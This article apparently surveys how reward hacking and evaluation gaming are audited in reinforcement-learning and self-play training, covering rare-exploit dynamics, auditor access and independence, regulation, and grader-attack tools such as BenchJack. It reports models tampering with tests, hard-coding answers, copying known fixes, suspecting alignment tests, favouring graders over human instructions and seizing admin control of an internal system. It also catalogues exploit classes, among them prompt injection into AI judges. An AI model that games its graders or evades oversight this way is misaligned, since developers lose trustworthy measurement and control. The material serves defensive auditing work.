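# Auditing the reward in self-play and curriculum training: how reward hacking and evaluation gaming are found

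## Rewards, self-play and what an auditor looks for

Reward auditing is the practice of checking whether the attempts that earn reward during an AI system's training actually do the task. The name is a working description that no profession uses yet, and most of the published methods come from AI developers and academic groups. Auditing is needed because of how reinforcement learning works. In this form of training, a system attempts tasks many times and an algorithm makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Nobody has to show the system how to do the task, but the score has to reflect everything the developers want, and the system can learn any behaviour that the score wrongly rewards.

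In each round of training, the model attempts a task several times. The model is also called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. Each attempt produces a trajectory, the full record of the model's reasoning, actions and outputs. A grader gives each trajectory a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. The next round starts from this slightly changed policy.

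The reward is a proxy, because the grader almost never measures exactly what the developers care about, such as working software. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts graders by where the judgement comes from. A reward model is a neural network that has learned from human comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. An AI judge is a language model that reads a response and scores it. A verifier runs code to put a program through a test suite, check a proof, or compare an answer with a known one. According to the survey, all of them reduce a goal with many aspects to a single number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score. A test suite covers only the inputs that its author thought to include, so even verifiers can miss faults, though they look the safest because their verdicts don't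 depend on taste.

A grader can make a false accept, which rewards a wrong attempt, or a false reject, which denies reward to a correct one. Auditors spend most of their effort on false accepts because training makes them more frequent. False rejects also do harm, though less obviously, because they lower the reward for honest work and so make cheating relatively more rewarding.

### A boat in 2016, a coding model in 2026

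The standard example of reward hacking comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed the score would still reflect progress in the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher than human players on average. The learning algorithm had worked correctly, since circling earned more points than racing. DeepMind (2020) later attributed the behaviour to faulty reward shaping, the practice of adding small rewards along the way to make learning easier, which can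 change which policy is best.

An exploit is a way to earn the reward without doing the intended task, and reward hacking is a policy's use of exploits. "Specification gaming" means much the same thing. Evaluation gaming is the corresponding problem when the score is used to rate or select a model. The term also covers models that behave differently when they are being tested.

Modern cases are harder to spot than earlier ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview in February 2026. Staff had seen the model address a "reviewer" in its answers and code comments, even when the task mentioned no reviewer. The habit had spread from training environments whose prompts did mention one. The model also kept piling on disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic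 resumed training from an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

One could hope to write a reward so well that none of this can happen. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out what that would take. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, with one version for the proxy and one for the true goal. The proxy is hackable if the set of possible policies contains any two, π and π′, such that

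J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, meaning that raising the expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward. Two policies that tie on either reward do not make the proxy hackable.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 in the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2), so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it is unhackable when the robot must pick a fixed set of rooms rather than choose at random, because no set scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

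However, the guarantee fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two in the wrong order. In general, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant, and so provides no training signal, or if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Language models sample their outputs, so the result for stochastic policies is the one that applies to them.

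*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that Skalse and colleagues' definition of an unhackable reward is too restrictive because almost no proxy can meet it. Skalse and colleagues themselves call the definition arguably too strict, since it counts a bad pair of policies even when training would never come near either of them. They also point out that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. An auditor who accepts both points stops trying to certify a reward as unhackable and instead looks for the exploits that this policy can reach on these tasks with this much training.

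### Self-play and curricula

That question is harder to answer when the tasks change during training. In self-play, the training system generates part of its own challenge, in one of two forms.

In self-play for games, an agent trains against copies of itself, as DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero did. The rules determine who won, so the grader is about as reliable as a grader can be, and the opponent gets stronger whenever the agent does. But the agent only meets opponents that play like itself, so it may not do as well against opponents that play differently.

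The second form replaces the opponent with a proposer, which writes tasks for a solver to attempt. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model plays both parts and trains without any human-written tasks. In one task type, the proposer writes a short program and an input, a Python interpreter runs the program to obtain the output, and the solver must predict that output. The solver earns 1 for a match. The proposer earns 0 if r̄ is 0 or 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise, where r̄ is the solver's average success over several attempts at the task. With eight attempts, a task the solver passes once earns the proposer 0.875, a task it passes six times earns 0.25, and an impossible task earns 0.

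Zhao and colleagues present feedback from a real environment as a help against the hacking that learned reward models invite. For the solver's final answer that is reasonable. The proposer's reward is more exposed, because it depends only on how often the solver passes. If the one pass in eight came from an exploit, the task would still bring 0.875, the same as an honest hard one, and the proposer would learn to write more like it. (Proposer–solver training can also simply collapse into tasks that teach nothing.)

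A curriculum is a rule that picks the next tasks based on the policy's current performance, for instance by dropping tasks the policy now nearly always passes. The proposer's reward in *Absolute Zero* acts as a curriculum because the tasks that earn the most reward change as the solver improves.

All of this makes auditing harder because a check made at the start covers only the tasks and opponents that existed then. An auditor may attack the grader on a thousand tasks before training and find nothing, but two hundred updates later the policy is working on tasks that nobody has examined. Human task-writers can cause the same problem without self-play. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 it was making new training environments faster than its systems could vet them. During a roughly month-long freeze that began in April, it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems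 ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

Exploits also change, even on a fixed set of tasks. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) followed two small models through reinforcement learning on programming problems where the models could rewrite the tests. In roughly the first ten steps, the models tried to tamper with the tests in a large fraction of attempts, but failed. They then went back to solving the problems honestly, with little success. From about step 25 they tampered in a different way, which worked and dominated the rest of training. Both models showed this pattern across five random seeds. An auditor who looked only at step 20 would have seen models that appeared to have stopped tampering.

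### How a rare exploit takes over

Dismissing an exploit because it turns up only once in a thousand attempts is a mistake, as a small calculation shows. The calculation is illustrative and uses invented numbers, and real training is noisier.

Suppose the policy uses an exploit in 0.1% of its attempts. The exploit earns the reward 95% of the time, and honest attempts earn it 30% of the time. If s is the exploit's share of attempts, its log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), start at about −6.91 and reach 0 when the exploit makes up half of all attempts. If each update raises the log-odds by 0.1 times the difference in success rates, or 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.065, the exploit reaches half of all attempts after 6.91 / 0.065, or about 106 updates.

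| Updates (approx.) | Exploit's share of attempts | Attempts that earn reward | Attempts that do the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| 36 | 1% | 30.7% | 29.7% |
| 72 | 10% | 36.5% | 27.0% |
| 106 | 50% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| 140 | 90% | 88.5% | 3.0% |

A third of the way to the halfway mark, the exploit has become ten times as common, but the reward has moved by only about half a percentage point, too little to notice on a chart. When the reward does climb steeply, it looks like success. Making the exploit ten times rarer at the start delays the takeover by only about 35 updates. A higher success rate for honest work delays it far more. If that rate were 80% instead of 30%, the takeover would need about 460 updates.

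The update rule is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy spreads according to its advantage over the alternatives. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that ordinary gradient training of a simple choice among options closely resembles this equation, and that a variant, natural gradient ascent, matches it exactly. Under the ordinary gradient, the push towards an option also depends on how often the policy already picks it, so a very rare exploit spreads more slowly at first than the table shows.

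*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that hosts reinforcement-learning runs, reports experiments on a one-billion-parameter language model. Prime Intellect asked the model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one arbitrary word. A word that appeared in 7.81% of stories before training reached half of them in 11 steps. One that started at 1.56% took 18 steps, and one at 0.31% took 45. The rarest, "Tuesday", started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that there is no safe level of rarity. The experiments are small, and the lowest starting rates are probably rough (0.16% would fit a single story in 640), but nothing in the results suggests a starting rate below which a word would be safe.

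How often a policy hacks at the start of training only partly determines when hacking takes over. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts hack. Some policies that hacked more at the start reached onset later. Onset came earlier with more attempts per task, and it could also come earlier when easy tasks were put first, which is the usual order. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order bunches hard tasks together late in training, where correct attempts are too scarce to compete with the exploit. In terms of the model above, the difference in success is widest on hard tasks. They also built a simulator of these dynamics and used it to pick four better orderings, which delayed onset in real training runs by an average of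 96.6% compared with four ordinary ones. An auditor should therefore ask about the order of tasks, even though it doesn't change the grader.

### Where an audit can act

The obvious symptom of over-optimisation is a proxy score that rises while independently assessed performance falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this as its working signal but warns that an exploit can be present from the first step, so there may be no point at which the two measures diverge. An exploit can also raise the score without changing the quality of the work. The paper therefore also examines disagreement between graders and the concrete mechanism of each exploit.

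*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the independent assessment is indispensable in an idealised case of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In this case, the verifier never rejects a right answer but accepts some wrong ones, and the auditor has the complete training record: every prompt, response and verdict, along with the policy's parameters and gradients. The record would have the same distribution whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were hacks, because training never uses the truth about correctness. No monitor that works from the record alone can tell the two situations apart. The auditor also needs something from outside the record, such as a person's labels on a sample of answers, a stricter set of tests, or a reader who knows what tampering looks like.

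*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four coding models on a leaky grader, kept a strict grader only for auditing, and reported pass rates on both. The strict grader provides a held-out score, a second measure of quality that the policy never trains on. This score stays informative only as long as nobody feeds it back into the reward.

An auditor can use such outside knowledge at several points. Before training, the auditor can attack the grader by looking for wrong answers that it accepts. The auditor also needs to inspect the source of the tasks, whether a team of engineers or a proposer, for as long as it produces them. During training, the auditor can read the trajectories to see how the policy earned its reward, which the reward alone does not show.

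The last point to check is the finished model, where habits from training can appear in a different form. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in an environment where they could override the check on their answers, then gave them separate programming problems. The exploit-like behaviour there was hard-coding the visible test answers. In one seven-billion-parameter model, its rate rose from 0.04 before training to 0.41 after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Testing at this stage can also miss a great deal. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

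## Deciding the scope, the access and who audits

Before running any test, the auditor and the developer have to agree on what counts as a hack, what material the auditor will see and who may publish the findings. The definition of a hack alone can decide the result. When METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimated in June 2026 how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, it got about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

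### What counts as a hack

A list of known kinds of reward hacking is a reasonable start. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that modified tests or scoring code, obtained the answer used to check their work, or exploited other loopholes in the task environment. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used a general rule that a model cheats if it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies the task disallows. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines reward hacking as getting credit through a shortcut without demonstrating the behaviour under evaluation. Both definitions leave hard cases open, and reviewers who have to decide these cases while reading attempts will probably be inconsistent.

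Suppose a model is asked to repair a bug that an open-source library's maintainers fixed in a later release. The model finds the release, copies the fix and passes every test. A working programmer might do the same, and the code is correct. But the model's developer wanted to teach debugging, and looking up the answer won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Three categories in OpenAI's playbook could apply to this attempt: reward hacking, contamination (the model could find the answer by browsing) and a broken problem (if the fix was in the repository's history).

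The ruling on copying can greatly change an audit's result. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. An auditor who forbids copying would reject those attempts, while one who permits it would accept them. In a run meant to teach debugging, copying should count as a hack. The auditor should also report the environment as faulty, since the obvious repair is to block the model's access to the later release.

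A special case for the tested input is easier to judge, because the specification either justifies it or doesn't. Some functions should treat an empty input differently. But Rogero quotes an OpenAI model in training that planned to report success immediately whenever the input was empty, because the tests only called the program and checked what it returned. Where the specification treats many inputs alike, the auditor can replace the tested input with another of them and check whether the program still works.

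When a model reaches a correct answer by a method the instructions forbid, the grader scores the answer correctly, but the reward still reinforces the method. The attempt should therefore count as a hack, whether or not the model "meant" to cheat. If the rule was never written down, the auditor should log the shortcut and ask for better instructions.

Better instructions may not be enough to prevent hacking. In a one-week project published by BlueDot Impact, a participant found that OpenAI's o3 hacked a model-training task in all ten runs. Telling it explicitly to train the model and not copy a reference one made no difference, while a line threatening disqualification for cheating cut the count to three in ten. These samples are tiny, but METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect cheating rates. The scope should therefore specify the exact wording of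 the instructions along with the definition.

It helps to label every rewarded attempt twice, once for whether the result is correct and once for whether the route was allowed. A wrong answer that passes weak tests by an allowed route is a false accept, which means the grader needs repair, but it doesn't have to be counted as a hack. Failed hacks are also worth recording, even though they earn no reward, because in *From Rebound to Remedy* failed attempts to tamper with the tests came before the successful ones.

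### What the auditor needs to see

The next decision is access. Each kind of material makes different problems visible.

| Material | What it lets the auditor find |
|---|---|
| Reward code and reward-model scores | Wrong answers that the grader accepts; rewards for irrelevant features |
| Environments, including files, tools and network rules | Leaked answers, tests that the model can edit, routes to the internet |
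| Trajectories | The exploits that the policy really uses, and how often |
| Reasoning traces | Plans to fool the grader; signs that the model suspects a test |
| Checkpoints saved during training | When a habit began and whether it is growing |

According to Rogero, OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and it scored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures above similar answers that didn't. Someone who reads only the answers can see the strange habit of mentioning goblins, but comparing the scores shows where it came from.

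Reasoning traces can change how an auditor interprets good behaviour. OpenAI's playbook describes a test in which Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by suggesting that high scores might trigger unlearning or block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, so its answers alone would have looked reassuring. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% of samples without the incentive.

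With access to checkpoints, an auditor can see how a model's behaviour changes during training. Rogero describes work by OpenAI and Apollo that tested what o3 does when human instructions conflict with what the grader rewards. The model favoured the grader, and did so more strongly as training went on. An auditor with only the final model could have measured this preference but not its growth.

The parties can test whether the agreed access is enough before relying on it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes an exercise in which one team trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. Auditing teams who didn't know this investigated the model with different levels of access, and the first team graded their reports on whether they had uncovered the objective. A developer could run a smaller version by planting a known exploit in a test run and giving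 the auditor the agreed access. If the auditor can't find the exploit with that access, the real audit needs more access.

### Three kinds of auditor

The developer's own team can see everything in the table during the run and can ask for the run to stop. It also has data that outsiders rarely get. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI checked its model on real coding tasks from its employees and found that in about one task in 400, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

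The drawback is that the team works for the people whose schedule a bad finding would delay, and the public can't check what the team leaves out. Full access also doesn't mean that anyone looks in the right place. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for over two months, first using it to pass messages and later gaining administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It revoked the access, patched the holes and continued training, and within days the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system.

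An outsider under contract has less at stake in the release date and may ask questions that insiders have stopped asking. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, working from evaluation results, an alignment audit and other evidence. Its follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about whether its training methods might make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. This finding about training came from interviews and written answers, without any access to the reward.

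Contracted outside auditors still depend on the developer, even when it doesn't pay them. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies supply it with model access and tokens. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, raw reasoning and other non-public information. Each company could redact what it had shared, and could quietly withdraw before approving the release of its information. METR writes that its need for good working relationships influenced these terms and how hard it fought redactions. In some cases it also left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

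An outsider who uses only public material needs nobody's permission to publish. The work can be quick; the BlueDot project took one week. But this auditor studies the finished model and has to guess what training rewarded. An auditor independent of the developer can also have an interest in the result. Cursor, for example, sells a coding product, so it has a commercial stake in how people rank coding models.

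Public material is the weakest basis for auditing a training reward because it doesn't give the auditor access to most of what the table lists. A sensible arrangement is for the in-house team to do the daily review and for a contracted outsider to review a random sample of attempts that the in-house team didn't choose.

### METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation shows what access a contracted outsider gets in practice. METR lists what OpenAI provided: the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version through an API, access to the model's raw chain of thought, a setup guide for OpenAI's Codex harness (the software that lets the model use tools), and updated answers to a questionnaire from the earlier pilot. The list doesn't include reward code, training environments, training trajectories or earlier checkpoints. METR could therefore catch the model cheating on METR's own tasks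 but couldn't trace the cheating to a particular reward.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. Both sides understood informally that the review was to check for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. METR could publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The June terms were weaker on this point than those of the earlier pilot, which gave the companies no right to approve the public report.

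In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits, partly because it had no right to disclose its findings and lacked the necessary access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also makes access a condition, defining a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". It proposes four assurance levels, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings.

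### What the rules require

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, applies this requirement to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. From 2028 they must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, although the developer may require on-site review and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

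DLA Piper (2026) limits the audit to the Act's section on safety frameworks, while Skadden describes it as covering the Act's obligations in general. The statute supports DLA Piper's reading because it requires an audit of compliance with "this Section". The section requires developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It doesn't mention rewards or graders. An auditor could examine them indirectly if a developer committed to checking them in its framework, because the developer has to comply with its own framework. The framework must also address the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight, and reward checks would fit there.

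California's law on AI auditors, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry, and from January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had a material role at the audited company in the matter under audit. Their reports must disclose material gaps in the evidence or access they had, which would be a useful rule for reward audits too. But a covered audit concerns only the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and AB 1405 doesn't itself require any developer to have a covered audit. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, SB 813, sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law.

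President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Its wording comes closest to covering training. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a commitment to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment". Under the accord, an internal team and an external auditor or evaluator then assess whether the controls work, and both report to an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, names no common auditor or testing method, so a company could meet its terms without showing anyone a reward function.

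None of the three texts expressly requires an audit of training rewards. A search in October 2026 found no published independent audit of a frontier laboratory's training rewards, though private ones may exist. METR's pilot with the four companies comes closest, but it assessed whether AI agents inside those companies could start running without human knowledge or permission.

### A scope statement for a coding run

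The following statement is for a hypothetical training run with invented numbers. A developer plans to train a model for 600 updates on 5,000 bug-repair tasks from open-source Python libraries. From update 200, a proposer adds tasks of its own. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

1. The audit asks whether the attempts that earn reward repair the bug described in the task. It doesn't assess the model's behaviour after release.
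2. An attempt is a hack if it earns the reward by changing tests or scoring code, reading the hidden tests, copying a published fix, or adding a special case that the specification doesn't justify. A correct repair by a route that the instructions forbid is also a hack. Reviewers record failed hacks separately.
3. A wrong repair that passes by an allowed route is a false accept. If a case fits no rule, two reviewers decide it, add the ruling to this statement and relabel earlier attempts to match.
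4. The developer supplies the reward code, the environments, the exact task instructions, all trajectories with unedited reasoning, a checkpoint every 100 updates, and logs from every internal system that an attempt can reach. The auditors work on site.
5. Before training, the auditors attack the grader on 200 tasks that they pick at random. At each checkpoint, they read 600 randomly chosen rewarded attempts from the time since the last one. If they find no hacks, the true rate is probably below 0.5% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/600), provided that they recognise every hack they read. From update 200, they read a further 600 attempts at the proposer's tasks.
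6. The developer pauses the run if more than six attempts in any sample of 600 are hacks, or if a single attempt reaches a system outside its sandbox.
7. The in-house team reads the samples. A contracted outsider rereads 100 attempts from each without seeing the first verdicts, and reports to a board committee instead of the head of training. Nobody audits an environment that they built, and the outsider's fee doesn't depend on the findings.
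8. The developer may remove trade secrets and working exploits from the public report, but it may not change the conclusions. The report lists any material that the auditors requested and didn't receive. If either side ends the contract early, the outsider may announce it.
9. Any change to the reward code, the tools or the proposer's instructions sends the grader back for a new attack before training continues.

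## Attacking the grader before training

An auditor attacks the grader before training to find where it accepts wrong work, before a policy learns from those mistakes. The auditor first maps where the grader relies on something the model controls, then scans for known kinds of flaw, then has a strong model try to earn each task's reward without doing the task, and finally runs the successful attempts to confirm that they are wrong. Most of the published evidence comes from benchmarks, which outsiders can obtain more easily than a company's training environments. Both, however, consist of a task description, a container (an isolated software environment) where the model works, and a program that scores the result.

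### Mapping what the grader trusts

The auditor starts the map from the scoring code and checks whether the model could have written or changed each input that the code reads. In a coding task, these inputs include the submitted files, the tests, the installed libraries, the clock and the report that the test framework prints.

SWE-bench Verified shows why the less obvious inputs matter. Each of its 500 tasks is based on an issue that the maintainers of an open-source Python project have already resolved. The model gets the issue and the old code and writes a change to the code (a patch), which hidden tests then check. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that these tests run in the same container as the patch. The evaluation software first restores the official test files, but it leaves other files that the patch adds, and some of these can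 change what the test framework reports. A nine-line file made almost every task count as solved.

The paper introduces BenchJack, a tool that guides a coding agent through the audit. The agent finds the scoring functions, task files and reference answers, records where the model's output reaches the grader, and lists every task. It then scans the benchmark for eight classes of flaw that Wang and colleagues derived from past incidents.

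| Flaw class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The model and the grader share an environment, so the model can alter the grading | SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in the container that holds the patch |
| Answers shipped with the test | The model can reach the reference answers | NetArena's public repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs text from the model as code | AgentBench does this with some answers to database tasks |
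| Prompt injection | An AI judge can mistake the model's answer for instructions | WebArena puts the answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it begins and ends |
| Weak string matching | The grader only looks for a short text somewhere in the answer | In WebArena, one long list of common answers matches many tasks |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The rules give credit for something other than the task | MLE-bench doesn't record a failure when its scoring code crashes |
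| Trusting untrusted output | The grader accepts a result that the model could have produced itself | FrontierSWE reads the reward from a file that the model can write |
| Excessive permissions | The model has powers that the task doesn't need | One AgentBench container runs with administrator rights |

Static-analysis tools, which search code without running it, speed up the scan by finding risky constructions. They are poor at finding logic errors, so the agent also has to read the code. A person can do the same scan with the paper's checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. One of the easiest checks is to submit an empty answer to every task. If any empty answer earns a reward, the scoring logic has a gap.

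In its last step, BenchJack builds an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The exploit may use only the information and actions available to a model in a normal evaluation. On ten popular benchmarks, BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit worked on every task in one subset, but the total stayed below 90%.

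The near-perfect scores are strong evidence, because anyone can rerun an exploit and check the score. The count of 219 flaws is weaker evidence, because a coding agent produced it and some of them can't be exploited on their own. The results also don't show how soon a policy would find these exploits in training, because BenchJack could read all the grading code and a policy usually can't.

Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. An auditor should deal with the benchmark-wide flaws first, because one isolation failure can expose a whole training set.

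### Having a model attack each task

A scan of shared code can easily miss tests that are too weak for their own task. To find those, the auditor gives a strong model each task with an added instruction to pass the grader without solving the task as intended. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks. A first round of more than 40,000 attempts found at least one apparent hack in 395 tasks. The team attacked those tasks more thoroughly in a second round and confirmed 331 as hackable.

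The second round used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 and produced 6,289 attempts. Of these, 3,632 were hacks, 1,441 earned no reward, and 1,216 solved the task properly despite the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,027 of the proper solutions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 38. An attacker that solves the task properly reveals nothing about the grader, so it is worth using more than one model.

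In 2,243 of the hacks, the submission passed the tests but contained no real logic. In 1,071 the attacker made up the expected output, and in 428 it replaced or altered system programs or libraries. One attempt can fall into several categories. Many tasks had more than one exploit, so an auditor who stops at the first would miss the rest. In a task about setting up a virtual display, for example, some attackers faked the installed packages, others the running process, and others the program that reports the screen sizes.

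A language model judged which rewarded attempts were hacks. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) report on the same audit in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. They checked the judge's verdicts by hand in 49 environments and found no false positives. That result would put the error rate below about 6% if the environments were a random sample, but they were the first 49 with a confirmed hack and may not represent the rest.

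The team has published three different totals for this audit, most recently in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). But all three papers report 3,632 hack trajectories.

| Published (2026) | Hackable tasks | Tasks counted | Share | Hackable in SETA | Hackable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 331 | 1,860 | 17.8% | 241 | 14 of 89 |
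| June | 323 | 1,968 | 16.4% | 238 | 13 of 89 |
| October | 409 | 1,860 | 22.0% | 238 | 47 of 89 |

The totals of 1,860 and 1,968 differ because the benchmarks overlap by 108 tasks, which the larger total includes twice. Dividing June's 323 hackable tasks by 1,860 gives 17.4%, close to the April figure.

The rise from 323 to 409 is harder to explain. SETA, the largest of the five collections, contributes 238 tasks to both counts, so all 86 additional tasks come from the Terminal-Bench family, including 34 from Terminal-Bench 2.0. (Elsewhere, the October paper gives SETA's count as 241, the April figure.) The number of hack trajectories stayed at 3,632, so new attacks can't account for the rise. Either the later count assigns the same trajectories to more tasks, or it relies on other evidence, and it isn't clear which. Citations of the audit therefore need the date as well as the number. A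 cautious reading is that the attackers could hack about 17% of the distinct tasks, and possibly 22%.

### How much the attacker should know

BenchJack could hack nearly all of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, whereas the June audit counted 13 hackable tasks out of 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The audit's attackers worked from the task description alone, while BenchJack read the grading code and found a flaw in the environment that the tasks shared.

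Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of such knowledge directly by attacking the same 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with three models under three conditions, before making any repairs. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of deliberate attacks that earn the reward without solving the task.

| Attacker | Task description only | With publicly known exploits | With the grading code |
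|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 23.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with the grading code than Claude Opus 5 did without it, so an auditor can make up for a weaker attacker by showing it the code. Showing the code also helps the auditor anticipate exploits that a policy might find only after many attempts. In a task from KernelBench, which rewards faster GPU programs, Zhong and colleagues reported that attackers with the code twice found the exploit of slowing down the baseline used for comparison, while none of 49 attackers without the code found it.

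Repeated attempts also increase the share of tasks on which an attack succeeds. When Gemini 3.1 Pro attacked from the task description, 23.2% of its attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded on 37.3% of the tasks. A report that gives only one of these rates, without the number of attempts, is hard to compare with others.

### Confirming that a passing attempt is wrong

A model told to cheat sometimes submits the right answer, and the tests pass either way. To tell these cases apart on SWE-bench Verified, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, June 2026, revised November) runs each passing patch alongside the reference fix that the project's maintainers adopted.

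1. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, receives the issue, the tests that a fix has to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which it must not copy. It proposes up to three wrong patches per task. Those that it rates at least 7 out of 10 for confidence go through the official evaluation software.
2. A text comparison discards passing patches that match the reference fix apart from spacing, comments and other trivial differences.
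3. For the remaining patches, another model writes a probe, a short program that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The model labels each input according to whether the issue describes it.
4. The probe runs twice on the reference fix, to exclude inputs with unstable results, and once on each patch. A patch that gives a different result on any remaining input counts as an exploit, and its task as hackable.

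Rajan ran 127 patches on 49 tasks, and 25 patches passed, covering 14 tasks. On three of these tasks, the only passing patches were copies of the reference fix, which left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. The June version lacked a check for copies and reported 28.6%.

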